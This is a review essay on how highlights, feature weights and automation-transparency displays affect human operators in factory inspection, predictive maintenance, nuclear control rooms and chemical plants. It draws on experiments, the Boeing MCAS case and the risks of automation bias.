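In Experiment 1, the measured effect of the boxes depends on how the trials are averaged. If every trial counts equally, so that more common types carry more weight, boxes cut errors from 14.3% to 8.7%. If each of the five types counts equally, boxes made almost no difference (13.9% without, 13.5% with). The same happened in Experiment 2, where errors fell from 24.3% to 12.5% by the first method and from 23.5% to 23.2% by the second.

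Both calculations are correct. Equal weighting counts misplaced highlights as heavily as correct detections, although correct detections were nearly five times as common. Weighting by frequency shows how participants performed overall, but the researchers chose the frequencies, so the result does not predict performance in a factory. By this second measure, participants in Experiment 2 who saw only the AI's verdict had an error rate above the 20% they would have had by repeating it, while those who also saw boxes did much better. In Experiment 1, participants also inspected some moulds without AI. Seeing the verdict alone did not improve on their unaided performance, but seeing it with a box did.

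A plant would want to know how many misplaced highlights it can tolerate. Consider only faulty moulds that the AI has correctly called faulty. Let g be the number of percentage points by which a correct box lowers errors, c the number by which a misplaced box raises them, and m the share of boxes that are misplaced. Gain and loss cancel when (1 − m)·g = m·c, which gives

m = g / (g + c)

- Experiment 1: 14.3 / (14.3 + 10.2) = 58%
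- Experiment 2: 30.8 / (30.8 + 24.8) = 55%

The actual share in both experiments was 18%. In a block of Experiment 2, boxes prevented about 22 errors per participant when detections were correct and caused about four when highlights were misplaced.

These break-even points are probably too generous. In both trial types the error is to pass a faulty mould, and the calculation assumes that a missed defect does equal harm in either. That was reasonable in the experiments, where the researchers balanced the faults across trial types. But a real highlighting method may be accurate on common faults and wrong on rare ones, and the rare ones may be worse. An air bubble spoils the look of a bar, but a nut in a bar sold as nut-free could put a customer in hospital. If a defect missed because of a misplaced box would do five times as much harm as one caught thanks to a correct box, the break-even share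 drops to 22% in Experiment 1 and 20% in Experiment 2, barely above the share the researchers used.

The calculation also treats c as fixed. Earlier studies of visual cues found that people rely more on cues that are usually right, and so make more errors when those cues are wrong. Better highlighting software would therefore produce fewer misplaced boxes, but each might do more harm. If over half the boxes were misplaced, inspectors would presumably learn to ignore them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* criticises the lack of heatmap audits, so few plants are likely to know their own m.

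### Borderline faults

Every mould in these experiments was either faulty or sound. Inspectors also have to judge items that are clearly imperfect but may be good enough to sell, and a highlight could change the standard they apply to them. Müller tested this in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* (2025). Participants saw faulty chocolate bars, rated the severity of each fault, and decided whether to keep or discard the bar. In half the trials, a heatmap over the image showed which areas had led an AI to judge the bar faulty.

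Heatmaps had no overall effect on how much chocolate participants discarded, but their effect varied with the type of fault. With heatmaps, participants discarded more bars when the fault was large and inconspicuous, and fewer when it was small and conspicuous. One plausible reason is that a heatmap makes faults look more alike by giving faint ones a bright colour and covering up striking ones, whereas the box in the earlier experiments left the fault visible.

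The shifts appeared only when participants relied entirely on the heatmap and did not inspect the original image. This suggests that requiring operators to open the original might help, but does not establish that it would. People who open the original by choice may be more careful anyway, and forcing the others to open it might not make them study it. Since borderline bars have no correct answer, a plant could not detect such a shift by measuring accuracy. It would have to compare discard rates with and without heatmaps for each kind of fault.

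### Older research on visual cues

Psychologists studied marks on images long before AI produced them. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld reviewed three decades of experiments in radiology, baggage screening and military surveillance, which show that visual cues greatly improve performance when they are right and greatly worsen it when they are wrong. When a cue marks one place and the target is in another, people often miss the target, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports this effect in breast screening, where marks on healthy tissue led mammogram readers to clear women who had cancer.

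The features that make cues effective also make them risky. In a 1993 experiment with radiological images, people found more tumours inside a suspicious area when it was marked with a full circle rather than a broken one, but they also missed more tumours outside it. Cues helped baggage screeners most when the screeners were inexperienced or the threat was hard to distinguish from harmless objects. The chocolate experiments fit this pattern, as both the benefit and the harm from boxes were more than twice as large in Experiment 2, which was harder.

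In older work, false alarms were often the most harmful kind of cue error, but they did no harm here. A sound chocolate bar still looks sound with a box around it, whereas a shadow on an X-ray or a stain on a pipe is ambiguous, and a mark may make the viewer more likely to see a fault. Plants that inspect such surfaces should expect false alarms to cause errors as well.

A narrower search does no harm if the marks are good. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who each read 150 mammography examinations with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%) and spent longer looking at lesions. They also got better at separating cancers from healthy cases, with their score rising from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

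*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used harder cases. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The AI's misses had no such effect in the chocolate experiments, but there the inspectors always saw the AI's mistaken "okay", either with or without boxes. The screening readers had no AI the first time, so their decline reflects the whole system and not just its marks.

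Highlights do not always narrow the search. In a pilot by Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lung when a box correctly marked a lesion. But they all read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been quicker the second time. The pilot also included 12 images with a lesion in one place and a box in another. The published totals imply that one radiologist, who went along with the system on 95% of all images, found none of these 12 lesions with the boxes shown and eight without them. The other two found 15 between them with the boxes and 13 without. Three readers are very few, but the differences between them resemble those between individuals in Dresden.

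Two thirds of the chocolate moulds had a fault, a far higher rate than on most production lines. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory study in which searchers missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of those that appeared once in a hundred images. Misleading cues also do more harm when targets are rare. The Dresden figures may therefore understate the harm from misplaced highlights on a line where a person inspects everything. They may be more accurate for lines where inspectors see only the items an AI has already selected.

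As a remedy, Kunar also tested showing the highlights only after people had searched the image themselves. University participants with no medical training searched mammograms for cancers that appeared in one image in ten, with red boxes that were sometimes in the wrong place. They missed fewer cancers overall this way than when the boxes were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Letting them choose whether to see the boxes worked less well, because they asked for them in only 34% of trials. Showing the boxes late could make the first search less thorough, since an earlier eye-tracking study found that people who expect such help cover less of the image on their first pass. In Kunar's experiment any such effect was too small to cancel the benefit, but she had made the cancers clearly recognisable once participants looked at them. The result might be different for faults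 that are hard to recognise.

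## Feature weights and decision rules for machine maintenance

Maintenance models mostly work on sensor readings such as pressure, temperature and vibration, and the reasons shown with their recommendations are often feature weights or if-then rules. An engineer cannot tell by looking at a pump whether its vibration reading should have had 40% of the weight, whereas an inspector who doubts a highlight on a photograph can look at the marked spot.

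### How software derives weights and rules

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used method for calculating feature weights. It takes the gap between the model's prediction for a machine and the model's average prediction, and divides that gap among the machine's readings. It borrows from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together.

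Suppose a model gives pumps in general a 20% chance of failing within a month. For one pump, it predicts 50% from the vibration reading alone, 30% from the temperature alone, and 70% from both. Vibration adds 30 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its weight is the average, 35. Temperature adds 10 or 20, so its weight is 15. The two weights add up to 50 points, the difference between this pump's 70% and the 20% for pumps in general.

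With n readings, the weight of reading i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of readings that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it is given only the readings in S. Five readings form 32 sets, but 68 readings form about 3 × 10²⁰, so software needs shortcuts. *Improving Explanations* (2026) used one called Tree Explainer for models built from decision trees. According to *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026), researchers still need to test how accurate such fast approximations are and how they affect operators' confidence.

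Feature weights are easy to misread. A negative weight means that a reading moved this prediction towards "normal", compared with the model's average output. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) points out that this does not mean the reading makes the model less accurate, because only removing the reading and testing the model again could establish that. A large weight does not identify the cause of a fault. For example, temperature may have the largest weight because a bearing is hot, while the cause is a lack of grease that no sensor measures.

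Weights also depend on how developers prepare the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) showed that an ordinary choice, such as sorting ages into bands, can change the SHAP explanation, and that someone could use such choices to manipulate the explanation. The experiments used data about people, but a plant that sorts vibration into "low", "medium" and "high" makes the same kind of choice.

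Decision rules come from decision trees, which sort cases by comparing measurements with a series of thresholds. The results along one machine's path through the tree form a rule, such as "IF oil temperature is above 60 °C AND pressure is below 140 bar, THEN minor malfunction." An engineer can check those thresholds against the gauges, which a feature weight alone does not allow. But many maintenance models are random forests, which combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees, so a single displayed rule is at best a summary.

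### Why a weight is harder to check than a highlight

To judge a feature weight, an engineer has to know whether the sensor was right and how much its reading should have counted. The Siemens inspectors only had to compare a coloured spot with a reference picture. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) likens a single point in a sensor trace to a single pixel, which may mean nothing by itself. The informative part may be a longer stretch of the signal, so developers often give models statistical summaries of such stretches, which gauges don't display.

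*An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) describes a system for a Portuguese metro operator. One of its written explanations gives "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window" as the most representative feature. This is a measure of the frequencies in one signal over a short period, which a technician standing beside the train could not confirm or dispute. The dashboard for maintenance experts is more useful because it shows each important feature's value and status, with normal and abnormal plots for comparison.

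The survey *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026) concludes that data scientists can interpret feature weights but that factory-floor operators can rarely act on them. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), process experts who reviewed the system consistently skipped the detailed weights and went straight to the recommendation. The developers then removed the raw SHAP values, and they rounded the other numbers because the experts preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". Skipping the weights prevents experts from being misled by them, but also from using them to catch errors.

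### One trial in the Toronto experiment

*An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency (i.e., seeing-into)* (Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe, 2021) tested whether feature weights and decision rules help people judge the condition of hydraulic equipment. The 24 participants were chemical-engineering students at the University of Toronto who had taken courses in process engineering and statistics. Ten had worked in the process industry, for about two years on average.

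In each trial, the AI estimated whether a valve, a pump or a cooler was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. The participant also gave their own estimate. Everyone completed four blocks of 12 trials: one without reasons, one with feature weights, one with decision rules and one with both. The AI was right in 40 of the 48 trials.

The researchers trained participants to follow a fixed procedure. Participants first read the current values of five designated features from line graphs. The screen held only three graphs, so opening a fourth replaced the earliest. For each value, a table then gave the probability of each state, depending on which side of a threshold the value fell. Participants averaged the five probabilities for each state and chose the state with the highest average.

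Here is how a trial with the cooler might go, with made-up numbers. The AI's estimate is "failure".

| | Normal | Minor malfunction | Failure | AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling efficiency | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.6 |
| Each of the other four features | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Plain average (the participant) | 16% | 50% | 34% | |
| Weighted average (the AI) | 8% | 30% | 62% | |

The participant's procedure gives "minor malfunction", but the AI reached "failure" because it gave cooling efficiency six times the weight of any other feature. Cooling efficiency is a "virtual sensor", a value that software computes from several real sensors, which makes it noisy. Participants had learned, as the company's best practice, that a virtual sensor value within 0.5% of its threshold must get the smallest weight of the five features. A participant who saw the weights could therefore look for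 a long bar beside cooling efficiency, check whether the value was that close to its threshold, and if so reject the estimate. Four of the AI's eight errors were of this kind.

In the other four, the AI used a feature outside the designated five. The weight chart showed this error directly because it listed the features the AI had used.

The decision rules showed less because they included only features with a weight of at least 0.2, so a wrong feature with a smaller weight did not appear. But they made the first kind of error easy to notice. The smallest of five weights that add up to 1 cannot exceed 0.2, so a virtual sensor close to its threshold should almost never have appeared in a rule.

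### No significant effect, and why that is weak evidence

None of the three displays had a statistically significant effect on correct judgements, on following correct recommendations or on overruling wrong ones. Trust (p = 0.73), workload (p = 0.75) and response time (p = 0.53) did not change significantly either. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the block without reasons.

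| Display | Correct judgement | Overruling a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 1.52 (p = 0.06) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |
| Decision rules | 0.96 (p = 0.88) | 1.30 (p = 0.55) |
| Both | 1.23 (p = 0.33) | 1.43 (p = 0.42) |

Feature weights came closest to showing an effect, with an odds ratio of 1.52 (p = 0.06). If participants had been right 80% of the time without reasons, that ratio would raise their accuracy to 86%, a useful gain for a maintenance department. Most of the apparent gain came from following correct recommendations more often (odds ratio 1.61, p = 0.07). But the researchers made nine comparisons of this kind, so a p-value of 0.06 in one of them would not be surprising even if the weights had no effect. The display with both weights and rules also did less well than weights alone, which counts against a real effect, although people may have found two displays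 harder to use than one.

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues found no evidence for the common belief that showing a rationale improves reliance and performance, but their experiment could have missed a large benefit or a serious harm. Each participant saw only two wrong recommendations per display, which gave 48 such decisions per display across the whole sample. The published estimate and standard error for feature weights give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 for the odds ratio of catching an error. If people caught half the AI's errors without reasons, they could have caught between 37% and 77% with feature weights.

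The reasons were also of little use in this task. The researchers wanted participants to be able to finish it in every condition, so the averaging procedure led to the right answer with or without them. Weights could help someone find out why the AI was wrong, or perhaps save some arithmetic. Reasons might matter more in a plant, where nobody has a table that gives the correct state.

The simplified model is a further limitation. The original random forest used 68 features: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of readings from 17 sensors. The researchers kept five features per component, all means that were consistent with engineering principles. They calculated the weights from how far each value lay past its threshold, instead of taking them from the model. They suggest that participants might have benefited more from the reasons without these restrictions. It seems to me at least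 as worthwhile to test whether participants would have benefited less, since few engineers could say how much the kurtosis of a pressure signal should count.

In a later talk, *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) drew on this experiment and a meta-analysis and went further, finding little evidence that transparency is a generalisable design principle.

### Other experiments on maintenance decisions

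Another Toronto experiment on reliability maintenance, by Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson (2023), examined how normative and contrastive explanations affect human performance. A contrastive explanation usually covers why the model chose one outcome over another, such as "failure" over "minor malfunction", while a normative one usually compares the case with what is typical. According to the project's description on the University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* page, researchers do not agree on which explanations, if any, help end users.

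Saliency maps highlight the parts of sensor data that most influenced a model's output, as heatmaps do for photographs. Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, tracked the eyes of ten people during a 20-decision predictive-maintenance task from textile-fibre production. Only some participants saw the maps. Those who did made slightly better decisions, behaved more like experts and were not significantly slower. They also trusted the model more and looked less at the input data.

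With ten people split between two groups, any of these differences could be chance. But the eye movements resemble those in the chocolate experiments, where a box drew attention away from the rest of the mould. An operator would have the best chance of noticing a failed sensor by looking at the input data. Azadi and colleagues ask whether the greater suspicion of the group without maps might be desirable.

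In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) tested only three experienced press-line operators at a simulated control panel. Each handled four faults with bare warnings and error codes, and the same four with causes, confidence cues and recommended repairs. Apak reports steadier trust and better awareness of the situation with the fuller display, but publishes no figures for accuracy or response time. The comparison also could not isolate the value of reasons, because the fuller display included recommended repairs.

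### Showing reliability or consequences

A maintenance screen can also show how reliable the AI is, or what might happen if the operator accepts its proposal. *Trust in an Autonomous Agent for Predictive Maintenance* (Simon, Rauffet and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of these two kinds of information on 39 engineering students who planned maintenance on a ship. The AI proposed to bring a job forward or postpone it by 30%, so a service due after 100 hours would move to 70 or 130. Students saw a statement that the AI was 90% reliable, a text about the risks to the equipment and the team's schedule, or both. The table shows how often they accepted the AI's proposals.

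| Information shown | Bring forward, critical part | Bring forward, less critical part | Postpone, critical part | Postpone, less critical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 90% | 100% | 95% | 68% |
| Risks | 80% | 26% | 31% | 80% |
| Both | 97% | 71% | 48% | 74% |

Students who saw only the reliability figure accepted nearly every proposal, including 95% of those to postpone work on a critical part. Those who saw the risks were far more selective. They serviced critical parts early and let the others wait, which looks sensible. In *Effects of agent transparency and situation criticality upon human-autonomy trust*, Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) also report lower acceptance when the system showed projected consequences in a highly critical situation.

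The 2022 study did not measure whether the students' decisions were right, and it had no group that saw neither kind of information. If the AI really was right on 90% of the proposals of each kind, most of the refusals were mistakes. Students who saw the risks turned down 74% of the proposals to service a less critical part early, but only 10% of all such proposals would have been wrong.

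## Showing what automation is doing in nuclear control rooms

Much of the automation in a nuclear plant acts without operator approval. A controller opens a valve to hold the water level in a tank, or an interlock stops a pump from starting, and operators may notice only the effect on the plant. If the tank leaks, the controller opens the inlet valve further and the level stays normal, so the only sign of trouble is a valve that is open wider than it should be. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists this kind of camouflage among the systemic failures of automation.

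One remedy is to show operators what the automation is doing and why, which human-factors researchers call automation transparency. At Siemens and in Toronto, the heatmaps and feature weights came with a recommendation about one item, and a person then decided. In a control room, the automation has often already acted, and the operator has to understand what it did and step in if it was wrong.

### Three experiments with licensed operators

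Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested this remedy in three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce the operation of a whole nuclear plant. Studies rarely use such participants, and 12 of the 17 studies in a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, used students or other non-experts.

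Experiments 1 and 2 dealt with automation that acts on single components, such as interlocks, controllers and protection systems. The new displays showed automatic activity next to the component it affected, and separate screens let operators follow controllers and automatic programs in detail. Operators also received messages about that activity. In Experiment 1 the information covered which equipment had failed but not why, while in Experiment 2 some messages also gave the reason.

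In Experiment 3, an automatic system carried out the procedures for starting up a cold reactor. Operators monitored it and intervened when it was interrupted. Two extra displays showed what the system had done so far, which part of the sequence was running, the actions still to come and any alerts. Without those displays, operators had to work out the state of the plant from its process readings.

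| Effect of the added displays | Single components (Experiments 1 and 2) | Whole procedures (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Process deviations detected | More | Fewer |
| Operating goals achieved | More | No difference |
| Awareness of the situation | Better in Experiment 2 only | No difference |
| Workload or perceived complexity | Lower | No difference |

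Van de Merwe and colleagues record the direction of each effect but not its size, so responses could have been faster by seconds or by minutes. Awareness improved only when operators learned both what had failed and why. This evidence is weaker than the response times because operators rated their own awareness, and their ratings may partly reflect how confident they felt. In another study in the review, transparency improved awareness on one measure but not on the same self-rating.

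The benefit did not recur in Experiment 3, where operators with the extra displays detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often. Perhaps an orderly list of completed steps gave them less reason to look at the plant, much as a red box drew inspectors' eyes away from the rest of the chocolate mould. But the displays were also on separate screens, while much of the component-level information was beside the equipment it described. Experiment 3 changed the type of automation, the place of the information and the operators' task at once, so it cannot show which of these mattered. A fairer test would show the procedure system's activity next to the valves and pumps it operates.

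*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, cites a 2009 experiment, presumably this one, as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Distraction fits the results better than overload, since operators reported no more workload with the displays than without them. Rajabiyazdi instead summarises the findings as showing that, as the automation became more capable, people who saw more about it performed worst but had better-calibrated trust. If so, a plant that judged the displays only by surveying operators' trust would have approved them even though they made operators miss more.

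Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency appears to work for component-level automation, but advise caution about extending it to systems that take over procedures.

### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

Some engineers use "transparency" for nearly the opposite idea. With a good remote-controlled arm, the operator seems to handle the object directly, and the better the technology, the less anyone notices it. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency. They call the display of a system's inner workings "seeing-into" transparency and suggest renaming it "apparency". A supplier who promises transparent automation could therefore deliver either a system that shows everything it does or one that operators never notice.

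Their example of automation that a manufacturer hid on purpose is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were too large to fit under the wings of the older 737, so Boeing placed them further forward and higher. That made pilots more likely to point the nose too steeply upwards after takeoff, which risks a stall. Boeing wanted the aircraft to fly like earlier 737s, partly because training pilots on a new type is expensive, so it added MCAS. When a sensor indicated too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilisers on the tail to push the nose down.

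MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX 8, could push the plane's nose down without alerting the pilots. Boeing left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Early in the design, the company considered a warning light that would have indicated a failure of MCAS but not its activation. It later merged that light with another system's failure indicator. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots fought to control the plane without being shown that MCAS was active, and 346 people died in the two crashes. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe, 2022) calls this a catastrophic failure of automation transparency.

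A display of MCAS's activity would probably have helped, even though it would have drawn on the same bad sensor. With a message that MCAS was lowering the nose because of a steep angle, the pilots would have known what was moving the aircraft and could have compared the angle with their other instruments. They would also have needed the means to act on that knowledge. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles on oversight, describes the authority and ability to intervene as a step beyond transparency. The 737 pilots could trim the stabiliser by hand, but they first had to realise that the stabiliser trim was the problem.

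Despite the crashes, hiding automation makes sense when people will almost never have to correct it. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of grip and saves thousands of lives a year, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would almost never have to correct MCAS, which could act on one faulty sensor reading. Skraaning and colleagues ask whether MCAS might have been safe in the background if it had compared several sensors.

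### The leading design model and its tests

The most developed plan for seeing-into displays is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues introduced for military systems. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The model has three levels, each of which adds to the one before:

1. The agent's goals, current state and planned action.
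2. The reasoning behind the action.
3. The outcome the agent predicts, and how uncertain the prediction is.

One experiment in van de Merwe and colleagues' review applied the model to a robot that moved with a squad of soldiers. The display showed the robot's current resources at level 1, its priorities at level 2 and the expected effect on its resources at level 3, together with the uncertainties.

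The model's best results come from tasks in which people judge a proposal. In one experiment, an agent proposed ways to defend a military base with unmanned vehicles, and participants had to choose the best plan. With more transparency, they accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, so a and r both rose, as they did with heatmaps at Siemens. A similar experiment also found more correct decisions. When people only watched the robot with the squad, the extra information hardly affected how well they spotted targets around them.

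Skraaning and colleagues went through the tests of the model up to 2020 and judged it premature to accept it as validated:

| Outcome | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, but did not always follow the predicted trend from level to level |
| Workload | Weak and non-significant effects, or large effects on only some aspects of workload |
| Trust | Sometimes compelling, sometimes limited to certain blocks of trials |
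| Situation awareness | Few results, with small effects or none |

In the entry on awareness, the report calls one set of effects small but gives their size as η² = 0.6–0.7. Effects that large would mean that transparency explained well over half of the variation, so the figures are probably a misprint for 0.06–0.07.

A more basic problem is that researchers have built the levels differently. The same kind of information could appear at different levels in two displays, even when both came from the laboratory that developed the model. A poor result might therefore reflect a poor display rather than a fault in the model. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted tests to include a baseline control group. Their own Experiment 3 had produced contrary results, but Bhaskara and colleagues had independently noticed the same inconsistency between designs.

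Supporters of transparency can point to pooled evidence. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which can raise accuracy by itself, so it is unclear whether people became better at catching errors. Rajabiyazdi doubts that such studies are similar enough to combine. Some displays gave the raw data behind the advice, some gave confidence ratings and others explained the algorithm, so an average across all of them is little help in choosing one for a plant.

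Results from recent experiments with unmanned vehicles conflict in much the same way. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, higher transparency made participants more accurate and faster, with less perceived workload and more trust. Telling some participants to slow down and check the display carefully whenever their trust was inappropriate did not improve accuracy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that more transparency shortened decisions without reducing errors, although the team's pooled data did show better accuracy. The participants were novices still improving at the task, and the advice was right 80% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that letting people choose their own level of transparency in the same experiment may have obscured the earlier benefit.

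*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) offers a possible reason why results vary so much: the extra information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. This fits the base-defence results and may help explain Experiment 3, where operators watched an automatic procedure and had no recommendation to judge. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the component displays in Experiments 1 and 2 helped without any recommendation.

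In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators as they interpreted information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Transparency improved these expert users' awareness too, without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the situation when the display included the system's reasoning. An operator facing a reactor upset may not have the minutes that a navigator may be able to spare for this.

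### From rule-based automation to machine learning

The three nuclear experiments used rule-based automation, and at least one dates from 2009. The main benefit from Experiments 1 and 2 should still carry over to machine learning. A display can show that a learned controller is closing a valve as accurately as it can for a conventional one, because it only records what happened.

The reason for an action is harder to show when the automation is a neural network. If an interlock blocks a pump because the suction pressure is below a limit, the reading and the limit are the whole reason, and an operator can check both. A neural network has no such rule to display. Feature weights and heatmaps are estimates of what influenced it, so explaining its actions to operators may help less than giving the reason did in Experiment 2.

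Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden research project in Norway, thinks a display could give operators the reasons and judgement behind an AI's conclusion, but does not expect them to see into its inner workings. Bye calls giving these reasons "seeing-through" transparency, but Skraaning and colleagues use that term for automation that operators do not notice. Skraaning and colleagues call a similar compromise "translucent" automation, in which operators get a simplified rationale for a system they cannot fully understand. In 2020 they knew of no established method for designing it.

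The nuclear experiments also cannot show whether reasons help operators accept good advice and reject bad advice, because the automation acted on its own instead of advising them. Studies of AI diagnosis, including those in chemical-plant simulators, come closer to testing this. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2025) tested AI support for diagnosing spacecraft faults. Participants did much worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and fuller explanations were especially useful in those cases. A second opinion would also be most useful in a control room when the diagnosis is uncertain.

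Newer nuclear experiments have mostly varied how much the automation does rather than what it shows, and the two described here do not establish what a plant should put on the screen. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) compared automation that waits for an operator's consent with automation that proceeds unless the operator objects. In simulated emergency procedures, the more independent version sometimes produced faster responses, but it did not reliably reduce workload and sometimes increased time pressure. Trust did not differ significantly between the two. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the best combined results in a steam-generator simulation with two designs, one that worked by consent and one that was highly automated.

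Halden's current experiments are more relevant to the 737 MAX problem. They test single operators on a simulated small modular reactor when automation fails systemically, for example by pursuing its own goals without registering a fault in the plant. Skraaning says the experiments study how such failures affect operators and which interventions help. IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs the research, lists a talk on the second experiment in its programme for a May 2025 meeting.

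The harm in Experiment 3 is the most worrying finding as AI enters control rooms. *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)* (2026) describes language models that explain faults and learning systems that manage anomalies in advanced reactors. If licensed operators checked less when they had an accurate list of a rule-based system's steps, they might also check less when a language model gives them a fluent but possibly wrong account of the plant. To keep operators alert, Bye suggests mixing good and bad advice at random so that they have to judge each item, which he calls a wild idea. This might keep them checking, but an operator in a real emergency could follow the bad advice.

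Maintenance is an easier place to start than the control room, because engineers usually have time to think through a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Bye therefore expects human oversight to work better there. But a bad maintenance decision can still affect operators later by leaving a hidden fault in equipment they will need in an emergency.

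## AI recommendations and alarm forecasts in chemical plants

When a chemical plant goes wrong, the operator may have only minutes to find the cause among many alarms and choose a response. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe an experiment on several aids for this job, including an AI that recommended actions. Ninety-two volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. After training in the process and its procedures, each person faced three upsets, always in this order:

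1. The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing into the tank, and the operator has to set the flow by hand before the pressure drops too far.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and meanwhile turn down the pump that draws methanol out of the tank.
3. A cooling fault, which nobody can repair from the control room, threatens to overheat the reactor. The operator has to call the supervisor and keep the reactor's temperature under control for up to 18 minutes, amid a flood of alarms.

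The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23.

| | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| Group 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| Group 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| Group 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Only the comparison between Groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the AI. Groups 1 and 2 differ only in alarm priorities, and Groups 2 and 3 only in the form of the procedures, so comparing Group 4 with Group 1 or 2 mixes the effect of the AI with the effects of these other changes. The experiment also had no black-box condition, in which participants would see a recommendation without the fault behind it, so its results can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the rest of the AI panel.

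### How the AI reached a recommendation

The AI in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) is built around a Bayesian network, a model of how likely different readings and faults are to occur together.

The model starts by looking for readings that do not fit together. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. But automatic mode normally keeps the flow up, so they actually coincide only 1% of the time. The conflict measure compares these figures:

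conf = log [ P(automatic) × P(low flow) / P(automatic and low flow) ] = log (0.045 / 0.01) ≈ 1.5

A value above zero indicates a conflict, and the model then checks whether a fault would explain it. If a failed controller has a probability of 1% in general but 80% given these readings, adding the failure to the evidence multiplies the ratio by 0.01/0.80. The measure falls to about −2.9, which is below zero, so the fault resolves the conflict.

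Next, the model uses the physical equations of the process to forecast the tank's pressure under each possible action, minute by minute for ten minutes. It assigns a cost to each bad outcome, such as about $1 million for a tank explosion, and picks the actions with the best expected result. In this case, it recommends switching the valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error, suggests a single value, 5.6. The system uses this value only if it lies inside the range, because the researchers did not want to rely on a black-box model alone.

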